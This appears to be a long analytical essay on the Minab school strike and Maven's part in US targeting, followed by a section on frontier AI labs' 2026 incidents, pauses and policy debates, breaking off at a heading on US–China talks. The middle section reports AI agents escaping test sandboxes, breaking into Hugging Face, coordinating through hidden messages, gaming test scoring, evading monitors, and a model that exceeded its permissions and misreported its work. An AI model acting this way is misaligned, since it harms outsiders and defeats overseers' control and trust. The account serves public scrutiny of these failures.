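Armed forces call the steps from intelligence to attack the "kill chain". For a fixed site such as a naval base, the American version runs roughly like this:

1. Intelligence analysts record what the site is and where it stands.
2. If the record is old, intelligence officers check it against newer imagery.
3. Planners choose the sites that serve the operation's aims, rank them and match each to a weapon.
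4. Imagery specialists, targeting staff and lawyers review the choices.
5. A commander approves the strike.
6. A crew launches the weapon at the recorded coordinates.

*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by the Los Angeles Times, places Maven between the first records and the later reviews. Maven combines more than 150 data sources in one display. Military Times reports that these include satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, and that the software also classifies targets, recommends weapons and puts together strike plans. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that, before the attack on Iran, Maven had cut much of this work to several minutes.

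Accounts of what Claude does inside Maven differ. According to Military Times, it ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But a New York Times report, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, says Claude does not directly create targets.

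These descriptions may be compatible, since a journalist could reasonably describe ranking a list of known sites as suggesting targets. The difference matters because a model that ranks sites from a database repeats the database's errors, while one that picks out new sites from images can add its own. The Minab site had been in the database for years, so the error much more likely came from there. The legal drafts could also repeat such errors, so a lawyer may receive a fluent argument for attacking a school that the record describes as a naval facility.

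Maven still includes the image-recognition software it began with. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. These figures are worrying, but they don't explain the Minab strike, where the mistake was about who used the building rather than whether one was there.

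### The school and its record

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building had once been inside the base. Amnesty International, cited by Military Times, used satellite images to date the wall separating the two to between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg found that the walls and separate entrances appeared complete by 2017, and that a 2018 image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website.

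In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times but nobody updated its entry, according to The Decoder's summary of a June 2026 Los Angeles Times report. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and the GAO warned in 2020 of long-standing deficiencies in the system.

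NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a New York Times report that targeting staff also used satellite imagery that was seven years old and did not show the school. This is puzzling, because imagery from about 2019 should have shown the same walls and playground as the commercial picture from 2018. The reported age may be only approximate. But if someone looked at a playground and still saw a military site, newer pictures might not have prevented the strike.

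In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault. Planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Guard Corps' navy was a high priority. The New Indian Express reported that the recent collapse of diplomatic talks left staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. They entered the Minab site into Maven still classified as a Guard Corps facility, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

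The missiles struck on a Saturday morning, when between 170 and 264 pupils were at the school, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. That article reports three missiles, while officials told Bloomberg there were two, both Tomahawks. Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission later determined that the school was "the intended point of impact". If so, the error was in choosing the target.

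Estimates of the number of people killed vary:

- The UN mission gave a total of more than 150, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Bloomberg gave the same total and added that at least 123 of the dead were children.
- Just Security's figure is at least 165 pupils, teachers and parents.
- Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reported at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12.
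- Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, gave at least 175 in the second week of March.

Iranian officials' death tolls ranged from 168 to 180. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quotes an Iranian-American journalist who said in March that nobody independent had confirmed them. Some of the confusion comes from mixing up the total with the number of children killed. *The Children of Minab* (2026), a report by the Iranian journalist Mohammadi, refers to 167 dead students in its English title, but its introductory note counts 168 dead, of whom 110 were students. A total of 150 to 180 deaths, including well over 100 children, fits most of the evidence.

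### What rests on unnamed officials

The Pentagon appears to have released no findings from its inquiry by late November. Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, would lead it. Members of Congress have said that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation.

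Public knowledge of the causes therefore comes mainly from anonymous sources. Bloomberg's sources for the September article included officials directly involved in the inquiry, and more than two dozen others provided background or described how targeting works. This is unusually good access, but those officials may have wanted to shift blame from analysts and commanders to software or budget cuts. The June report on the analyst's note doesn't independently confirm the September article, because it also seems to have been Bloomberg's work.

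Only the unnamed officials have described how much Central Command's staff trusted Maven. That part of the account is less secure than the parts anyone can check by comparing the satellite images or looking for traces of the school's website.

Senior officials have said little publicly that helps explain the mistake. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the inquiry was "complex" because the school sat on an active Iranian cruise missile site, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*. An active base next door might explain why planners were interested in the area, but not why they aimed at a building that a wall had separated from the base for years. The UN mission concluded in September that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike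 was a war crime. The White House dismissed the report, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

### Old data and human error

Former military officials told the news site Semafor that "humans — not AI — are to blame", Military Times reported. In March, officials familiar with the inquiry also thought that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, according to Samaa TV. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes partly autonomous drones, had no inside knowledge but thought the missiles had almost certainly gone to the coordinates they were given.

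The Pentagon had problems with its targeting data before it had Maven. In the mid-2010s, some of the data on targets in Syria was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once directed Maven, said a command had no excuse for not verifying its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

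The outdated record is the best-supported explanation for how the school got onto the list. A planner without AI could have chosen the same building from the same entry. The strike still counts as a deployment error, even if Maven ran as designed, because the targeting system as a whole failed. Current data or effective human review would probably have prevented the strike. TRT World quotes the geographer Craig Jones saying that nobody could rule out that AI had failed to recognise the school. That caution was reasonable in March, but nothing that has emerged since suggests that Maven itself first classified the building as military.

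Even if people were at fault, the software may still have contributed, because a decision to trust AI too much is itself a human error. The outdated record also doesn't explain why every later reviewer missed it.

### Automation bias and the missing second opinion

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence behind each target. The officials did not know why staff expected this.

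Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but added that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir may therefore be right about its obligations without having answered the officials' complaint. It had employees at Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running, so it was better placed than most suppliers to find out what users thought the product did.

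The officials describe an error in which staff apparently assumed that Maven was performing a check that nobody had instructed it to perform. This is not quite ordinary automation bias, but the result could be the same, because a reviewer who thinks the software has compared the record with recent pictures has less reason to look at them.

Software can also appear more certain than it should. Military Times describes an experimental Air Force targeting system that in 2021 was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 per cent confidence. The general who described it blamed the training data rather than the algorithm, though the distinction makes little difference to someone deciding whether to trust the result.

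Adding more reviewers helps only if they can find different evidence. If five people work independently and each has an even chance of spotting a mistake, all five will miss it about three times in 100. If they all rely on the same wrong record and none looks beyond it, they will miss it every time. The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high throughout the review. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov could compare a satellite warning with separate radars. The reviewers of the Minab target could have consulted recent imagery or the school's own website, but apparently nobody did in time.

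After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Such a check was evidently feasible, and it might have saved the school if Palantir or the Pentagon had added it earlier. But it would have needed access to the analyst's 2019 note or to recent images, and nobody has said publicly whether it would have caught this error.

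The case for automation bias is plausible but incomplete. The officials have not said how many people misunderstood Maven, or whether any of them reviewed the Minab site. It is also unclear whether those people would have checked the record themselves without Maven. Until the Pentagon publishes its inquiry, automation bias is better treated as a likely contributor than as the main cause.

### Too little time and too few people

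A single team working around the clock for three days would have had just over four minutes for each of 1,000 targets. The Pentagon had more than one team, so it had more time per target than that, but each target could involve a lot of material. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*, citing the Washington Post, reports that planners added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the weeks before the war, and that some of the intelligence was several years old.

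Maven sped up preparing the target list much more than it sped up carefully checking each building. That can turn human review into a bottleneck, and a commander under pressure may respond by giving each reviewer less time. Haste could explain why nobody caught the outdated entry in late February, but not why it had gone uncorrected for about nine years before anyone was in a hurry.

Target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a proposed target, might have caught the mistake, but it is optional under American doctrine. One former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip it for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether the review included vetting. If staff skipped vetting to save time, the Minab strike would be a clear case of corner-cutting.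 If they vetted the target and still approved the school, the explanation would lie less in a lack of time and more in the quality of the review.

There is firmer evidence that the Pentagon had weakened another check. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Biden administration built up teams that map where civilians are and suggest ways to attack that endanger them less. Hegseth dismantled most of them. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut several of these teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people in all, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the wider programme in 2025, as Hegseth made "lethality" a top priority.

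No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not compulsory but had become routine. The officials blamed the staff cuts and a separate decision to keep the team out of planning. Bloomberg considers it unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site, but there is good reason to think it might have, because the team's job was to look at what surrounded a target. Even if its members had believed the building was military, they might have found a school advertised online at the same location.

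### What happened when Maven reached Somalia

One strike can't show whether Maven makes civilian deaths more or less common. Researchers need a larger set of strikes for that, and Somalia offers one of the few available. In November 2026 Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from reports by local people, media and officials, published Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) in partnership with the news site The Intercept. The study compares the two years before Maven's object-recognition software arrived at Baledogle, a base used by American special forces, with the two years after. It takes the arrival date, December 2017, from *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

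Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the study's figures. The last row of this table shows the deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
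| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the threefold rise in deaths came from the rise in strikes, but deaths per strike also rose by about a third. That is a poor result for a technology that its supporters expect to protect civilians. Asked about the study, a Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology "critical" to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Shabibi found no evidence that introducing Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

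The study cannot show that Maven caused the increase, and The Intercept's article does not claim it did. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, American forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. His administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the danger of each one.

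The data have weaknesses too. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so some of the 153 may not have involved Maven. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. If the two groups found or counted incidents differently, the method would have changed in the middle of the later period. A more convincing study would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, using records that only the Pentagon could provide.

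Manson's interviews offer some evidence that the Pentagon thought Somalia required less caution. Colin Carroll, who managed Maven's introduction into the field, told her that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Manson writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high" there. This was true for the Pentagon, but the risks to Somali civilians were no lower. She also reports that the first Maven models detected objects correctly less than 30 per cent of the time in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. These figures may overstate the problem in Somalia, because engineers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

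Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria in which better detection seems to have led to civilian deaths. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He told the broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

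If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected the vehicle, but someone misjudged who was inside. At Minab, the location was also correct, but its use was misjudged. Better object recognition would not have prevented either mistake, and it could make such mistakes more frequent by giving commanders more targets.

### How much the AI race contributed

The immediate pressure at Minab came from a war with Iran, which is not a leading competitor in AI. The administration wanted to cripple Iran's forces before they could strike back, and it would have wanted that whether or not China was building AI. No available account suggests that anyone shortened the review of the Minab target because of a Chinese system.

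Rivalry with China helped justify the technology. While leading the Pentagon's work on AI, Shanahan predicted that it would play a central part in any conflict between the two countries and that their algorithms would fight each other within 20 years. That expectation favours a system that can process targets very quickly. Hegseth's acceleration strategy was only seven weeks old when the war began, so it can't explain how Maven became central to American targeting, though it may have discouraged people from slowing down.

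Without that rivalry, Maven might have been less advanced, and planners might have produced a shorter list for the first day, giving reviewers more time for each site. But the Guard Corps' navy was a high priority, so the shorter list might still have included the same wrong entry. The known reasons for cutting the civilian-protection teams also appear unrelated to the race. Hegseth wanted a more lethal force, and the cuts would have left the same gap in a military that used no AI.

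China may have contributed indirectly, by drawing intelligence analysts' attention away from Iran's navy. According to the New York Times report in the Oman Observer, the navy was historically not a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the target database. The agency concentrated more on Iran's missiles and on other concerns such as China and North Korea. If more analysts had been watching Iranian naval sites, the agency might have updated the Minab entry. That would be an effect of military rivalry in general, not of a race to develop AI.

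The strike did not slow the adoption of Maven. Within weeks of the deaths at Minab, the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, signed a memo making Maven a permanent Pentagon programme and pressing all branches of the armed forces to adopt it by September. By contrast, NASA waited more than 20 months after the Apollo fire before launching another crew.

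## The frontier laboratories' incidents and pauses, 2026

Unlike the Pentagon after the Minab strike, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026, usually for a few weeks, after their models broke into other organisations' computers. In the simplest theoretical models of racing, a developer with close competitors does not pause, so these pauses are evidence that competition leaves some room for restraint. How much room depends on how much the companies lost by pausing and how they had treated earlier warnings.

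### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it did not intend to release, could attack computer systems. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and relied on isolating the test computers from the internet. Agents running on the models got out anyway. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, and copied four private collections of its code. The prototype did most of the damage.

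The sequence in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* begins two months earlier:

- **8–13 May:** OpenAI accidentally gave agents in training some tasks that they couldn't complete without files from the internet. The agents began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store.
- **26 May:** Agents had reached the internet by this date. At about the same time, an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden access.
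- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to the cyber tests, but those on call advised that OpenAI did not need to stop them.
- **5 July:** The software store had crashed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline and began closing the gaps they knew about.
- **7 July:** The tests resumed.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again.
- **19–20 July:** After a new alarm, OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in, which Hugging Face had announced on 16 July.
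- **25 July:** OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype.

OpenAI therefore had at least three warnings, and it restarted the tests two days after the most serious one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reached much the same conclusion. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and adds that its incident leaders did not know in early July how important the messages were.

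The advice of 27 June is the closest thing in this account to corner-cutting, because staff considered stopping and decided to carry on. OpenAI does not explain why. The staff may have been protecting a schedule, or they may have thought that odd behaviour was normal in a hacking test.

The outside review leaves out the weeks before the tests resumed, when OpenAI could have prevented the break-in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems. According to Greenblatt, about 1,200 agents used the message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task in the test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it.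 Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July, which began the day the tests resumed.

### Faulty tests

OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages that drew other agents into the attack. The agents also found previously unknown flaws in the software. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, but OpenAI had not applied it to these tests.

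Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests that were supposed to keep them away from real systems. The Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured and that the incidents went back to April. In September, Amodei attributed the incidents partly to broken training environments that the company had failed to filter out, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). A training environment is a set of practice tasks and tools, with a way to reward the model for success. If a task can't be completed honestly, the model may learn to cheat.

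OpenAI's agents later improperly accessed websites of US federal agencies and an Australian government portal for health statistics, according to Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*. In September a configuration error gave another OpenAI research model limited internet access. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

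People in a hurry misconfigure tests and set impossible tasks, but so do careful engineers, and a company has little reason to disclose that it was rushing. The incidents happened during training and testing, so they were not strictly deployment errors. The Apollo 1 fire also happened during a test, but it killed NASA's own astronauts, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests harmed outsiders who had not agreed to take part.

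### A changed pledge and shorter tests

The clearest sign that rivalry weakens restraint came in February 2026, before any of these break-ins, when Anthropic dropped its promise to stop developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy took effect on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum to Amodei, which was part of a separate dispute with the Pentagon over how the armed forces use Anthropic's models.

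This resembles the rule in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader becomes less cautious as its lead shrinks. A respectable argument for it is that if the most careful developer stops and the rest continue, the least careful may end up ahead. But every developer can think of itself as the careful one, and the Future of Life Institute found that other companies had also weakened their promises to pause.

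A laboratory can weaken a promise without skipping a check. The best-known report of shortened testing dates from April 2025, when the Financial Times wrote that OpenAI had begun giving some testers days to examine new models, where they had once had months. Its unnamed sources blamed competition, and the competitors it listed, Google, Meta and xAI, were all American. The report is direct evidence of shortened checks, the third step in the chain from rivalry to error. It isn't evidence of the fourth step, because it linked no harm to the shorter tests.

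Anthropic has also warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue. Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the warning from the prospectus that the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Companies list even remote risks in such documents, but this warning matches what Anthropic's executives say elsewhere.

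### The pauses and what became of them

Both companies nevertheless held back work several times during the year.

| Decision | Length | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos, a model that is good at finding software flaws | February to June | It released a more restricted version in June |
| OpenAI pauses training aimed at deployment (August) | Two weeks | It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
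| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments (August) | Several weeks | It was still revising its training environments in late November |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | 11 days | It resumed training on 1 October |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Never released | It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic delays training its next model (November) | At least six weeks | It plans to start in January 2027 |

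Of these decisions, withholding Mythos probably required the biggest sacrifice. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's later estimate that Anthropic gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, the decision fits the theory quite well, since a developer far ahead of its rivals can be careful without falling behind.

OpenAI's September pause was much shorter, but the company used it to run a check it had badly needed in July. It had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and routes to the internet, which OpenAI then closed. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, and took this as evidence in favour of its existing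 protections. OpenAI now trains its models without internet access.

The repairs may be incomplete. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that an earlier review had found several other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

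Eleven days is a small part of any lead OpenAI has over a Chinese developer. If OpenAI had run the same exercise after the 26 May warning, it might well have found the weaknesses that its agents used in July. Competition is therefore a poor justification for waiting, though it may partly explain the delay.

OpenAI was releasing models quickly when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra and then two smaller models that same month. The Blaze's *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for keeping to its assigned task and its permissions. She also criticised how the model reported its work to users.

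This was a real decision to forgo a product because of a test result, but it also made commercial sense, because customers would soon notice an agent that exceeded its instructions and misdescribed what it had done. OpenAI's standard also had not kept GPT-6 Astra off the market. On 28 September Britain's AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, had carried out unrequested attacks in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

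OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after cancelling its predecessor. According to The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI said the new model is priced lower than GPT-6 Astra and needs less output to finish difficult tasks. Neither claim shows whether the new model stays within its instructions better than the model that failed.

### Anthropic's November delay

Anthropic's latest delay affects pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The company postponed the start from November to January so it could protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident caused the delay. He has promised to extend it if the improvements are not good enough by January.

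Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and more than 100 others are to follow, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It is also testing a rule that bars it from using a model that advances the frontier for research meant to make later models more capable until 14 days after training. Safety and security research are exempt.

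*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile article that quotes Amodei at length, reports that he called the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. By that account Anthropic had no large lead, so its conduct in November was more cautious than the policy it had adopted in February required.

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check any of this. Anthropic alone knew the original date and will decide when it is ready. Smaller research projects continue. Anthropic also released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Only later did it announce that it was holding back general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. The share price rose by about 7 per cent on the morning that the delay made headlines,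 but index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

Nobody can audit the delay, as the sceptics say, but those who dismiss it as purely for show probably go too far. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had put off training a new model for more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. The company seems to have rescheduled some work, and to have given up less than the word "pause" suggests.

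### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at first, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later counted 1,324.

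The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to create the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which the signatories fear could move too fast for humans to control. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not request a pause. They argued that no company or country can slow the field alone.

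The Google employees who protested over military contracts had asked their own employer to give up business, whereas "Pacing the Frontier" asked a government to act, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Signing it therefore carried less risk than the Google protest and committed nobody to stop working.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) is useful evidence of what people inside the laboratories believe. It described them as agreeing that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no laboratory can slow down alone. The pauses that followed show that the second claim is too strong, at least for delays of a few weeks. It is also a convenient belief for people who worry about the work but want to keep doing it.

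### Amodei's essay

Amodei made a more detailed case on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons why he changed his mind about speed. First, AI systems had begun to contribute heavily to building their successors, so progress had accelerated since the summer. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned group could do. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take control of computers across the whole internet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

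He thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now, he argues, developers would know how to use the time. He proposes three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives independent evaluators roughly the access that an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some of this would need government help, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.
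3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a developer easier to watch but doesn't slow it down. Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators.

Amodei writes that an extra "year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He later estimated that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown that long would erase the lead unless China also slowed or the lead grew. He therefore also wants tighter restrictions on chips, better protection against the theft of models and action against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

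The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* criticises this combination of slowing down and trying to pull further ahead. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard that sees a chance to overtake stops racing when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and depriving it of chips does not make it more afraid. The article also argues that probably no one could verify a limit on how fast AI improves itself. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks from outside like one answering questions.

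Others think Amodei worries too much about China. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing how a better model would lead to military dominance. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Zvi says he believes the American lead is larger than Amodei says and that the United States has room to take reasonable precautions. ChinaTalk gives Zvi's view some support by arguing that slower American releases would leave Chinese developers less to copy.

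### Chinese rivals or American ones

Most of the evidence suggests that the day-to-day hurry comes from competition inside the United States. If Anthropic delayed by six weeks, it could lose its place ahead of OpenAI or Google but would keep most of its lead over DeepSeek or Moonshot. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its training run. The Financial Times' sources blamed American competitors for OpenAI's shorter tests, and Amodei attributes the "race to the bottom" to commercial incentives.

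Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, goes further and blames a handful of unregulated companies that are competing for market share and investors' money. He adds that Anthropic is currently winning and so has an interest in rules that would preserve the current order. That is a good reason not to trust Amodei to write the rules, but it doesn't refute his description of the race.

China matters more to whether anyone will impose a common limit. If a law slowed every American developer equally, none would lose ground to the others, and the domestic reason for haste would largely disappear. The usual reply is that China would then catch up. President Trump answered Amodei's essay by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei uses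 the same argument against going further than he proposes. He calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he says, authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

Competition with China gives Washington one more reason to let American developers race one another. If there were only one American developer, it would lead its Chinese rivals by six months or more and could use that time for a good deal of testing. Chinese competition is therefore a weak explanation for an ignored alarm or a hurried test in 2026, though a better one for the lack of a law.

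None of the pauses lasted long enough to show how much competition with China limits the laboratories' restraint. The longest, over Mythos, lasted about four months and applied only to the model's release, so Anthropic could keep using and improving it internally. A developer that stopped training for a year would learn much more about whether the fear of Chinese competition is justified, but none has offered to do so.

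### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei says the accord also recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

The accord is voluntary and does not limit how quickly companies proceed. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so the government can't use it to fine a company or block a release. A critical audit might embarrass a company that cares about its reputation for safety. The administration can also hurt companies that displease it without using the accord, as it did to Anthropic in February.

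Even willing companies have found it hard to keep their promise of access. According to Zvi, evaluators at the laboratories get less access than employees do, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. With full access, an evaluator at OpenAI in June might have seen the alarm and reported it to someone more senior than the staff on call, though under the accord that person would still have been free to let the tests continue.

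In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress for stronger rules. Developers would have to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could stop training or a release if the danger was unacceptable. If a new model was much more capable than the last, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help improve the next generation. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had not explained who would control the regulators, and that large laboratories would end up writing rules to suit themselves.

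His objection applies to most regulation of powerful industries, and a law could reduce the problem by requiring regulators to publish their reasons and allowing appeals. The delay is harder to avoid. If Chinese developers ignored the rule, a few delays of two or three months each could use up a lead of six to 12 months. The less willing China is to accept a similar limit, the more Amodei's plan depends on chip controls to keep China behind.

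## American and Chinese agreements on AI risk, 2024–2026

American and Chinese officials have discussed the dangers of AI on and off since 2023, and their talks give some evidence of China's willingness to accept limits. They have agreed on a principle about nuclear weapons, a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither government has promised to slow its AI companies or let the other government inspect them.

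### Geneva and Lima, 2024

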